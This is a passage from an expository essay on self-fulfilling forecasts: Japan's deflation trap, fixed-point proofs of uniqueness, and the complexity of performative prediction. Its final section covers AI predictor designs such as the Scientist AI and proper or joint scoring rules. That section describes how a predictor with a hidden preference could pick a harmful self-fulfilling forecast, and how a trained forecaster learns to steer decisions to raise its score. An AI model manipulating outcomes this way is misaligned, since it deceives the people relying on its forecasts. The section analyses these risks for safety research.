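They conclude that, on balance, Japan moved to the deflation regime in the late 1990s and the United States did not after 2008, though the results depend somewhat on how they set up the model. Hommes and colleagues cite a 2013 version that dates Japan's switch to 1999. The conclusion about the United States seems to have been less settled, since Piazza's *Self-fulfilling deflations* (2015) reports that a 2012 version by Aruoba and Schorfheide found that a sunspot had lowered American inflation expectations in 2008 and 2009.

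*Understanding Persistent Stagnation*, by Pablo Cuba-Borda and Sanjay Singh, compares the self-fulfilling trap with another explanation for Japan's near-zero interest rates, secular stagnation. Under secular stagnation, the real interest rate needed for full employment falls permanently below zero, for instance because the population ages and people save more. The central bank then cannot cut its rate far enough, even if people still have confidence in its inflation target. Cuba-Borda and Singh estimate a model of both explanations using Japanese data on output, consumption and inflation from the end of 1995 to the end of 2012.

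In this comparison, whether secular stagnation or a self-fulfilling trap fits Japan better depends on an assumption about sunspots. Many paths stay close to the unintended steady state, so the model does not determine how far inflation jumps after a shock such as a change in productivity. The economist must specify how sunspots are correlated with such shocks. If the correlations are zero, or if there are no sunspots, secular stagnation fits better. If the economist chooses the correlations that fit the data best, the self-fulfilling trap fits better. But that choice gives the trap more freedom to fit the data, and no theory determines what the correlations should be.

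Whether a policy helps can depend on which explanation is right. In this model, extra government spending reduces unemployment under secular stagnation but increases it in the self-fulfilling trap. Greater wage flexibility has the opposite effects. Cuba-Borda and Singh therefore look for policies that work in both cases, and find that a minimum wage does, because it limits how fast wages and prices can fall.

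### A slow slide that people expected

Bullard found the original paths from the target to the trap unconvincing, because interest rates and inflation swing widely on them and people must foresee every swing. In Japan, by contrast, inflation fell by about four percentage points between 1992 and 2002, fairly steadily except around a tax increase in 1997. Piazza proves that sticky-price models also allow smoother declines like this, under almost any rule that provides some stimulus when inflation drops. Even a tiny loss of confidence can start such a decline under a weak rule, but a larger loss is needed if the rule is very stimulative.

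Piazza then reproduces Japan's decade with a fall in productivity growth, a sunspot that lowers inflation expectations, and a fairly weak active rule with a coefficient of 1.38. A self-fulfilling slide could therefore have produced the data, but the match cannot show that a sunspot occurred, because the calibration assumes the sunspot and nobody observes it.

Forecast errors offer a more direct test. On a self-fulfilling slide, people expect the deflation that occurs. If new shocks keep causing the deflation, inflation is repeatedly lower than forecast. Professional forecasts of Japanese inflation were persistently too high over the three-year periods ending from 1992 to 2006, which favours the shock explanation. But Piazza notes that forecasters also overestimated inflation in other advanced economies, and finds that people had anticipated the rest of Japan's disinflation once this common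 error is subtracted. The test therefore supports a self-fulfilling slide only with this adjustment.

Gorodnichenko and Sergeyev, in *Zero Lower Bound on Inflation Expectations*, report that households in American, European and Japanese surveys do not expect deflation, even where lasting deflation is a strong possibility. When they add this limit on expectations to a New Keynesian model, the self-fulfilling steady state with deflation disappears. Professional forecasters may have foreseen Japan's deflation while the households whose spending matters did not. Surveys measure forecasts directly, but economists still need a model to identify whose forecasts determine prices.

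### What option prices add

Inflation also responds differently in the two regimes when the real interest rate falls. If the real rate in the worked example falls from 2% to 1%, inflation in the unintended steady state rises from −2% to −1%. Near the target, a lower real rate brings the nominal interest rate closer to its floor, so the central bank has less room to cut it in a slump and inflation is more likely to fall below the target.

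Thomas Mertens and John Williams tested predictions of this kind in *What to Expect from the Lower Bound on Interest Rates* (2021), using options on future interest rates and inflation. An option pays out only if the rate passes a stated level, so prices for different levels show how likely traders think each range is. As the real rate fell, these probabilities changed in the way the target equilibrium predicts. Mertens and Williams found no evidence for the liquidity-trap equilibrium.

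This evidence concerns what traders expected, so it bears more directly on the question than an economy's position on a graph. But people pay extra for insurance against bad outcomes, so an option's price reflects both how likely traders think an outcome is and how much they fear it. Traders who give the trap a very small probability could also be right even if the economy later falls into it.

### Quiet inflation after 2009

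In *Michelson-Morley, Fisher, and Occam* (2017), Cochrane drew a more radical conclusion from the American experience. From the end of 2008, the Federal Reserve held its interest rate near zero whatever inflation did. If that made policy passive, the standard New Keynesian model allows sunspots to move inflation, so Cochrane expected inflation to become more volatile, but it remained stable. He recommended adopting the fiscal theory of the price level instead, with a passive interest-rate rule.

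Christiano (2017), in *Comment on Cochrane, “Michelson-Morley, Fisher and Occam”*, replied that policy had never become passive in the relevant sense. The rate was stuck at its floor, but people expected the Fed to respond actively to inflation once it could. Under that expectation, the standard model rules out sunspots while the rate is at zero. Christiano does not consider this an after-the-fact excuse, because Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford had predicted in 2003 that inflation would be constant while the rate was at its floor. Even if policy had become passive, the model would only have allowed sunspots, not predicted them.

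Surveys support Christiano's claim about expectations. From 2009 to 2011, professional forecasters consistently and wrongly expected the Fed to raise its rate within about a year. If the chance of an increase had been one in four each quarter, the chance of the rate staying at zero for three years would have been only about 3%. Christiano accepts that the wait was longer than people expected, but does not see this as a reason to doubt the standard account.

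Christiano's reply removes the contradiction, but it also makes quiet inflation weaker evidence for the standard account, because a model in which sunspots can but need not occur is compatible with both quiet and volatile inflation. Quiet inflation is harder to reconcile with models in which an economy stuck at the floor spirals downward. Japan and the United States both spent years near zero, and neither experienced anything like the laboratory's 20% deflation. One explanation is that they never crossed the boundary, and another is that government spending and bond purchases stopped them from crossing it.

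### Japan leaves the floor

Japan's interest rate was near zero for most of the time after 1999. Consumer price inflation passed the Bank of Japan's 2% target in April 2022, during a worldwide surge in prices. The bank ended its negative interest rate in March 2024 and raised the rate to 0.75% by December 2025, its highest level in about thirty years.

Japan's exit rules out the view that it was in a slide, like the one from 1.9% to −2%, that everyone knew to be permanent. But the trap that Karel Mertens and Morten Ravn studied ends with some probability each quarter, and in the model of Aruoba, Cuba-Borda and Schorfheide a sunspot can move the economy into or out of the deflation regime. People in both models expect that the trap may end, so Japan's exit is not evidence against either model.

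An ordinary slump in demand also ends when the shock that caused it fades. The timing does not distinguish the two explanations either, because energy and import prices rose at about the same time as inflation in Japan and could have raised prices directly, changed what people expected, or both. Telling these apart would require knowing what would have happened to Japanese inflation without the worldwide surge.

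Japan did not move neatly from one steady state to the other either. In November 2025, inflation was about 3%, while the Bank of Japan's policy rate was still 0.5%. At that inflation rate, the rule in the worked example would have set the policy rate at 5.5%, and the Fisher line with a real rate of 2% would have put it at 5%. Japan was far from both steady states, and its central bank was not following the rule that creates them.

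## What a proof of a unique self-consistent forecast must show

A proof that an economy has only one self-consistent forecast has to start from the response function, which gives an outcome for every forecast, including those that nobody publishes. Data from the economy cannot show how many self-consistent forecasts it has, because only one comes true at a time. The monetary example shows how a proof of uniqueness can fail even after a careful check around the forecast that people actually hold.

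### Existence without uniqueness

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. Correcting the forecast for this reaction seems not to help, because people react to the corrected forecast too, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, recall that this regress led to the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

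Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered the argument for prices, and Herbert Simon answered it for election forecasts. They showed that some forecast needs no correction. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and that the response function $F$ is continuous. Let

$$g(x) = F(x) - x.$$

Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so $g(0) = F(0)$ is at least zero and $g(1) = F(1) - 1$ is at most zero. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several forecasts at once.

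The proof does not limit how often $g$ reaches zero. If $F(x) = x$, every forecast is self-consistent. Forecasts of 0% and 100% then make the outcome certain, while a forecast of 50% gives the event a 50% chance and has the largest average squared error of any forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecast can be self-consistent and still be as inaccurate as any alternative. Perdomo also points out that the 1954 papers did not explain how to find a self-consistent forecast efficiently.

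Without continuity, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Suppose a school helps students whose forecast is 60% or less, and that this help raises a student's chance from 40% to 80%. Any forecast up to 60% then leads to a chance of 80%, and any higher forecast leads to 40%, so no forecast comes true. The cutoff makes the response function jump over the line where outcome equals forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump among students in Wisconsin.

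They also discuss a simpler case, in which the outcome is 1 after any forecast up to 0.5 and 0 after any higher one. A forecaster who always publishes the latest outcome as the next forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo show that choosing at random among several forecasts solves the problem in a weaker sense. In this case, the forecaster could publish 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The outcome would be 1 half the time, and no single number would fit the outcomes much better than these forecasts do. But the forecasts would be right only on average, since the outcome is always 1 after 0.50 and always 0 after 0.51.

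Existence can also fail for reasons other than thresholds. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

### The interest-rate example as a response function

As in the learning models, the forecast determines current inflation. In the worked example, lenders who forecast $a$ percent require a rate of $2 + a$, and setting the rule $1 + 1.5\pi$ equal to that rate gives

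$$F(a) = \frac{a+1}{1.5} \qquad \text{for } a > -2.$$

| Forecast | Inflation that results |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.00 |
| −1.9 | −0.60 |
| −1.99 | −0.66 |
| −2 | anything at or below −0.67 |

The slope is 1/1.5, or 0.67, at every forecast above −2%. Someone who tested a million forecasts in that range would find the same slope each time and only one self-consistent forecast, 2%.

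At a forecast of exactly −2%, lenders accept an interest rate of zero. The central bank sets that rate whenever inflation is −0.67% or lower, so all those inflation rates are compatible with the forecast. The graph of the response function is therefore vertical at this forecast and includes the point where inflation is also −2%. This makes the forecast self-consistent, although applying the slope test at higher forecasts would not reveal it.

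A slope test can miss the second solution even when the floor is not perfectly flat. Suppose that near the floor the bank still cuts its rate by 0.05 points for each point inflation falls, and the rate reaches zero when inflation is −2%. The response function then has a slope of 20 for forecasts between −2% and about −1.93%, and a slope of 0.67 above that. The steep part covers less than 2% of the distance between the two steady states.

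### An authority that can offset only so much panic

The same thing can happen with a published probability. Let $p$ be the forecast probability that a bank will fail this month. If nobody expects a failure, the probability is 2%. Each point of forecast risk adds 1.6 points of actual risk, because depositors withdraw their money. An authority lends to the bank, which takes off 1.2 points for each point of forecast risk, but it can take off no more than 30 points in total:

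$$f(p) = 0.02 + 1.6p - \min(1.2p,\; 0.3), \quad \text{capped at } 1.$$

The authority reaches its limit when the forecast is 0.25. Below that, $f(p) = 0.02 + 0.4p$, which equals $p$ at 0.033. The slope there is 0.4, so small errors fade quickly. Above 0.25, $f(p) = 1.6p - 0.28$ until it reaches its cap of 1 at a forecast of 0.8. It equals $p$ again at 0.467 and at 1, so those forecasts also come true.

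Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.4 and then repeatedly replaces the forecast with the probability that results from publishing it. The table compares this sequence with one that starts at 0.5.

| Revision | Start at 0.4 | Start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.194 | 0.603 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 1.000 |

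The two starting forecasts lie on either side of 0.467, where the slope is 1.6, so revisions move the forecast away from that value. One sequence settles at 0.033, and the other reaches a forecast of certain failure.

A stronger response by the authority improves the slope test result without removing the other solutions. If the authority removes 1.5 points of risk for each point forecast, instead of 1.2, the slope at the lowest solution drops to 0.1. But the authority then reaches its limit sooner, at a forecast of 0.2, and the forecasts 0.467 and 1 remain self-consistent. Eliminating them would require a limit of more than 62 points of risk, about twice the present one, and the slope near 0.033 does not depend on that limit.

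Past data would not reveal it either if every earlier forecast had been below 0.25, because the record would fit the line $0.02 + 0.4p$ perfectly. At a forecast of 1, that line gives a 42% chance of failure, but the true chance is 100%.

### When slopes are enough

A slope test proves uniqueness if it covers every self-consistent forecast. If $F$ is continuous, outcomes stay between 0 and 1, and the slope of $F$ is below one at every self-consistent forecast, then there is exactly one self-consistent forecast.

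To prove this, consider $g(x) = F(x) - x$ again. At each self-consistent forecast, $g$ is zero and its slope is negative, so $g$ is positive just to the left and negative just to the right. Each such forecast therefore has some space around it that contains no others, so a bounded range can contain only finitely many. If there were more than one, we could pick two neighbours, $a < b$. But $g$ is negative just above $a$ and positive just below $b$, so it must cross zero between them, which contradicts the assumption that they are neighbours.

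This condition allows the slope to exceed one elsewhere, so it is weaker than the global sensitivity bounds under which retraining always brings a predictor closer to a single stable point. But checking it seems to require a list of all the self-consistent forecasts, which the proof was meant to supply.

Sometimes the equation itself avoids this problem. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Applications of the Poincaré–Hopf Theorem*, use a model of an epidemic. With a single population, the infected share $x$ changes at the rate

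$$b(1-x)x - dx,$$

where $b$ measures infection and $d$ recovery. At any steady state with some infection, $b(1-x) = d$. Differentiating the expression and substituting this condition leaves $-bx$, which is negative wherever the steady state is. Infections therefore return to every such steady state after a small disturbance, so there can be only one. Ye and colleagues prove the same for networks of populations, and show that it remains true if the authorities speed up recovery as infections rise.

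They also have to choose a range that excludes zero infection, which is another steady state, and they check that infections move inward from every edge. They consider the difficulty of finding a suitable range a drawback of the method.

### Why the usual number is odd

As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, $g$ starts at or above zero and ends at or below it. Its downward and upward crossings of zero must alternate, so there is normally one more downward crossing than upward. A self-consistent forecast has index $+1$ if the slope of $F$ there is below one (a downward crossing) and $-1$ if the slope is above one (an upward crossing), so the indices normally sum to $+1$. For the bank, the indices are $+1$ at 0.033, $-1$ at 0.467 and $+1$ at 1.

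The number of self-consistent forecasts is therefore normally odd. Exceptions arise when the response function touches the line without crossing it. If the authority's limit were exactly 62 points, for instance, only 0.033 and 1 would be self-consistent, but any change in the limit would result in either one or three solutions.

The monetary example has two steady states without any such coincidence, because its outcomes are unbounded. At a forecast of −2%, the vertical line extends downward without limit and never turns back toward the forecast. The indices at 2% and −2% are $+1$ and $-1$, so they sum to zero. Evans, Honkapohja and Mitra limit the fall in output in their 2022 model, and a third steady state, stagnation, appears.

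### Forecasts of several things at once

Now suppose a forecaster publishes $n$ numbers, such as a failure probability for each of $n$ banks. The slope becomes a matrix $J$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the effect of forecast $j$ on outcome $i$. The index of a self-consistent list of forecasts is the sign of

$$\det(I - J),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With one forecast this is the sign of $1 - F'$, as before. If the response function is smooth, keeps outcomes strictly inside a suitable range and has no solution with a determinant of zero, the indices again add up to $+1$. A positive determinant at every solution therefore proves that there is only one. Holden's P-matrix condition is a related determinant test for linear models with a floor.

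Checking each bank separately is not enough. Suppose that a one-point rise in a bank's own forecast raises its risk by 0.2 points, and a one-point rise in the other bank's forecast raises it by 0.9 points. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(I-J) = 0.8^2 - 0.9^2 = -0.17.$$

Every entry is below one, but raising both forecasts by a point raises both risks by 1.1 points. The indices of all solutions must add up to $+1$, and this solution has index $-1$, so there must be others, normally at least two. A negative determinant at any solution is therefore enough to disprove uniqueness, but a positive one does not rule out other solutions elsewhere in the range.

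The index also connects uniqueness to learning. At an E-stable solution, every eigenvalue of $J - I$ has a negative real part, which makes $\det(I-J)$ positive. So if every solution is E-stable, there is only one. If two are E-stable, at least one other is not. This fits the model of Ashwin and colleagues, in which forecasts rarely stay near the middle of three steady states.

The reverse does not hold. If $J$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 3, the determinant is $(-1)(-2) = 2$, but small errors in either forecast grow. In *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) make the same point about games, where a positive index does not guarantee that players will learn to reach an equilibrium. Forecasters may therefore never reach a self-consistent forecast, even if it is unique.

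They also describe another meaning of a positive index. In a finite game, an isolated equilibrium has index $+1$ exactly when it can be made the only equilibrium by adding options that are inferior choices at that equilibrium. Players would never use those options there, much as a government never has to carry out a promise that rules out deflation because people believe it.

Determinant tests need special care at kinks and ties. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) applies the test to a model in which players propose coalitions according to the payoffs they expect. The determinant is positive wherever each player has a single best coalition to propose, so if several sets of equilibrium payoffs exist, at least one must occur where some player is indifferent between coalitions. Similarly, the second solution in the interest-rate example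 lies where the response function stops being smooth.

### The cost of checking

Testing whether a given forecast is self-consistent can be easy. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that a predictor is stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same predictor. This check covers only one predictor, and others may also pass it.

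Finding a stable predictor can be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors with many parameters and uses a number $\rho$ to measure how strongly people react. In its simplest case, retraining replaces the forecast with the outcome, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the response function can magnify a difference between two forecasts.

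If $\rho$ is below one, repeated retraining converges to the only stable point. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once $\rho$ is slightly above one, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but researchers know no fast general method for finding one. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

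The reason is that a mild response function can have the same solutions as a much more complicated one. Let $T$ be any response function and let

$$G(x) = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda T(x)$$

for some small positive $\lambda$. A forecast is self-consistent under $G$ exactly when it is self-consistent under $T$. With the bank's response function and $\lambda = 0.01$, the slopes of $G$ are 0.994, 1.006 and 0.99, yet 0.033, 0.467 and 1 all remain solutions. The price of a small $\lambda$ is precision. An outcome under $G$ differs from the forecast by only a hundredth as much as under $T$, so a forecaster has to measure much smaller errors.

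The result holds even if the forecaster minimizes squared error, people's reactions are linear, and each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Without these bounds, the forecaster could find a stable point by solving a system of linear equations. The bounds make the problem hard, just as the lower bound on interest rates turns a simple linear model into one with several solutions.

Anagnostides and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, the number of predictors a forecaster must try grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever method the forecaster uses. This result does not rely on any unproved assumption about computers. In practice, each trial might mean publishing a forecast and waiting for people to react.

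Proving uniqueness also requires ruling out every other solution. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that, for three-player games in which a team faces an adversary, it is NP-hard to distinguish games whose approximate equilibria all lie close together from those with two far apart. An efficient general test is therefore unlikely to exist.

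These are worst-case results, and some response functions are much easier to check. Suppose that raising any forecast never lowers any outcome, as in a panic, and that forecasts come in whole percentages. A forecaster can start with every forecast at 0% and repeatedly replace the forecasts with the resulting outcomes, rounded to whole percentages. The forecasts never fall, so they eventually stop at the lowest solution. The same procedure started from 100% stops at the highest solution. The solution is unique exactly when both runs end at the same place. For the bank, they end near 0.033 and at 1, so the test correctly shows that there are several solutions.

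Each step before the end moves at least one forecast by a point, so ten forecasts need at most about 1,000 steps in each direction, although there are more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (2020) shows that the number of trials must grow in proportion to the sum of the forecasts' ranges. With less convenient orderings of the possible forecasts, a test may have to examine a fixed share of all the possible forecasts, even when one solution is already known.

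The run from the top also has a practical drawback, because the forecaster must begin by announcing that every bank is certain to fail. The forecaster can run it safely on a model of people's reactions, but the proof then depends on the model's accuracy.

### A different meaning of "local"

In performative reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy for choosing actions, and the policy changes the environment in which the system acts. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy globally stable if no other policy would do better in the environment created by the deployed policy. Local stability is a first-order condition, which requires only that no small change to the policy offers an immediate improvement. This distinction between local and global stability does not concern the number of solutions.

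The local and global conditions both add up the gains from acting differently in each situation. The local condition weights each gain by how often the deployed policy reaches that situation, while the global condition weights it by how often the alternative policy would reach it. A large gain therefore counts for little in the local test if the deployed policy rarely reaches the situation where it occurs. Mandal gives an example where local stability holds exactly, but even random mixtures of policies fall short of global stability by a fixed margin.

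Mandal also shows that an algorithm can approach local stability no matter how the environment responds to the policy. The guarantee therefore holds whether the environment has one solution or many, whereas local determinacy is a kind of uniqueness.

### Covering the whole range

A proof can combine tests at particular forecasts with a limit on how sharply people react. Suppose the outcome never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the forecast. If a published forecast $p$ misses its outcome by a gap $h$, there is no self-consistent forecast closer to $p$ than

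$$\frac{h}{1+K}.$$

This holds because moving the forecast by some distance can close the gap by at most $1+K$ times that distance. For the bank, $K$ is 1.6. A forecast of 0.25 leads to a probability of 0.12, and this gap of 0.13 rules out any other solution between 0.20 and 0.30. Enough such tests can cover everything except the neighbourhood of the intended solution, where the gap shrinks to zero and the proof needs a slope bound instead.

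No finite number of tests can establish $K$ itself, because a steep stretch could lie between two tested points. The bound must come from knowledge of how people and institutions react, including the point at which an authority runs out of money or an interest rate reaches its floor. If a decision depends on a threshold, no finite $K$ exists at the jump, and the proof must treat each side separately. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of forecasts. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 points for one forecast and about 26 billion for ten.

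Forecasts of sequences need something more. Consider the linear inflation model without a floor, and suppose a forecaster publishes inflation for the next $T$ periods. Inflation in each period depends on the forecast for the following one, so $d_t = d_{t+1}/\phi$, where $d_t$ is the deviation from target. For three periods, the matrix of reactions is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/\phi & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1/\phi\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(I-J) = 1.$$

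The determinant is 1 for any number of periods and any positive $\phi$. So the test yields exactly one self-consistent sequence under both passive and active rules, even though a passive rule allows infinitely many paths near the target.

The sequence is unique only because the calculation fixes what people expect after the last period, and a different expectation would give a different sequence. If people expect a deviation of $d_{T+1}$ in period $T+1$, the deviation in the first period is $d_{T+1}/\phi^T$. With 20 periods and an expected final deviation of 0.1 points, the first deviation is about 0.00003 points when $\phi$ is 1.5, but more than 100,000 points when $\phi$ is 0.5. The single path that Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup find for each maximum duration of a shock also depends on where people expect the economy to settle.

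A strong response to inflation makes the starting point almost independent of the terminal expectation, but the rest of the sequence still depends on it. In the worked example with the floor, if people expect inflation of −1.9% after 20 periods, the only self-consistent sequence starts at 1.9988%, practically indistinguishable from the 2% target, but ends in deflation.

A model with an infinite horizon has no last period, but it still needs a terminal condition. The proof of local determinacy supplied one by requiring inflation to stay within a band around the target. A proof of global uniqueness would have to justify excluding every path that leaves that band. Requiring inflation to stay bounded is not enough, because the slide from 1.9% to −2% is also bounded.

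## How predictor designs handle several self-consistent forecasts

Some AI safety researchers hope to build systems that answer questions but never act, so that people decide what to do with the answers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a design, the Scientist AI, but warn that if several forecasts would each come true once published, even a system that only predicts could freely choose among them.

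For the bank whose rescuer can offset at most 30 points of risk, forecasts of 3.3%, 46.7% and 100% would each come true if published. Something other than accuracy must therefore determine which forecast people see. A system with a hidden preference for bank failures could publish 100% without ever giving a wrong answer.

### Rewarding accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a formula for rewarding forecasters under which honesty pays best, as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. One common rule charges a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, where $p$ is the forecast. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

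$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. When $q$ is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and does best by reporting $p = q$. When publishing $p$ changes $q$, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work this out for a response function that is a straight line, $F(p) = p^* + \alpha(p - p^*)$. If the slope $\alpha$ is below one, $p^*$ is the only self-consistent forecast. Suppose $p^*$ is 0.6. Raising the forecast slightly above 0.6 adds almost nothing to the first term, which is at its minimum there, but it moves $q$ away from one half and so lowers the second. The forecaster therefore gains by exaggerating. For slopes below one half, the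 best forecast is

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{1-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\left(p^*-\frac12\right).$$

| Slope | Best forecast | Probability that results | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.613 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

In the last row, the forecaster does best by announcing that the event is certain, although its probability is then only 80%. The self-consistent forecast of 0.6 would give a penalty of 0.24 in every row.

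The problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any $p^*$ strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function with a slope below one everywhere whose only self-consistent forecast, $p^*$, is not the best one to report. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at 0 and 1.

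They then bound the error. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a forecast $p$ that turns out to be accurate. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

$$p - F(p) = F'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The error is larger when people react more strongly to the forecast and smaller when the rule penalizes inaccuracy more sharply. For the squared penalty, the fraction equals $p - \tfrac12$, so the error is at most $L/2$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the response function. If $L$ is below one, the best forecast is also within $L/(2(1-L))$ of the self-consistent one. The errors in the second and third rows of the table match the formula, since they equal the slope times $p - \tfrac12$. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear response functions, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

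With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If $G'(p) = e^{Kp}$, the fraction is $1/K$, so a slope of 0.4 and a $K$ of 40 keep the error within one percentage point. But the same small mistake then lowers the forecaster's score almost 800 times as much near two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all response functions of a given maximum slope.

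None of this makes the forecaster choose the harmless forecast. For the bank, a forecast of certain failure carries no penalty, because the failure is then perfectly predictable, while a forecast of 3.3% carries an expected penalty of 0.032. Someone who tested only forecasts below 25% would find that the forecaster does best by reporting zero, a small and apparently harmless understatement of the risk, but over the whole range it does best by announcing that the bank will fail. The exponential rule also favours the highest of several accurate forecasts, and its mirror image favours the lowest, so whoever writes the scoring rule may be choosing between panic and calm without knowing it.

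Repeated retraining avoids this incentive because each round improves the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer because the system doesn't choose its final forecast to serve a goal. The starting point determines the final forecast, as it did for people who learn to forecast inflation.

### Supposing that nobody reads the answer

A user can also ask how likely an event would be if the system's answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. Bengio and colleagues (2025) discuss such counterfactual questions. The answer doesn't have to be consistent with its own effects, so it can be unique however people would react to it. The user chooses the hypothetical situation, and the system doesn't have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

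Suppose that rumours create a 30% chance that the bank will fail if nobody publishes a forecast, so the counterfactual answer is 30%. Once depositors read that answer, the actual chance falls to 20% under the response function. If worse rumours raised the counterfactual answer to 50%, publishing it would make failure slightly more likely.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer, and that the person asking knew it would. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different world from the one they are in. The objection is serious for a bank run, where readers' beliefs matter most, but much weaker for a question such as whether a chemical is toxic.

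The answer can also fail to be unique. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the assumed situation has probability zero according to the system's data, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so the system can again choose among answers, which the question was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the assumed situation to be consistent with the system's knowledge, and suggest that a second copy of the system assess whether showing people the answer would do harm.

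### A separate forecast for each action

A forecast often affects the world only through one decision maker's response to it. That person can ask for a separate forecast for each available action, so that no forecast affects the outcome it predicts for that action. But the forecaster may then gain by steering the decision. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) illustrates this with an earlier example by Othman and Sandholm.

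A decision maker can choose an action that leads to a good outcome with probability 50% or another that does so with probability 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it reports the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports only a 20% chance of success for the first action, the decision maker takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

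Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. An easier question then raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster benefits from it. If one forecaster dishonestly says 20% for the first action, a rival can honestly say 50%. The decision maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each action, so it takes the first action. The rival's expected score is −0.69 against −0.92 for the dishonest forecaster, so the rival gains 0.22 and the dishonest forecaster loses the same amount.

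In every equilibrium of this game, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every forecast for that action is honest. Forecasts for rejected actions can vary, because nobody checks them. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only those whose scores sum to a constant can achieve this. In a small simulation with eight actions, ordinary training at first improved forecasts across all actions, but accuracy then fell sharply as the model learned to steer the decision, which did not happen with competitive scoring.

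The guarantee covers every forecast the decision maker could receive, not just those near the honest one. But it assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities and that the list of actions captures every way the forecast can affect the outcome. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but leaves open what to order. A forecast that lunch will disappoint can come true by leading the professor to order something cheap. For the bank, the rescuer can ask what would happen under each lending policy, but thousands of depositors also read the answer. A policy of lending at most 30 points' worth of help still has three self-consistent forecasts.

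### One posterior, and a separate program that publishes

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide the Scientist AI into two parts. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold is ordinary code around it that controls what is published. The paper gives requirements and proofs for such a system but does not build one.

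Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from updating a fixed prior on a fixed dataset $D$. The posterior probability of $y$ given $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \frac{P_0(y, x, D)}{P_0(x, D)},$$

where $P_0$ is the prior. This is a single number whenever the denominator is positive, and nothing in the formula requires a forecast to match its own effects.

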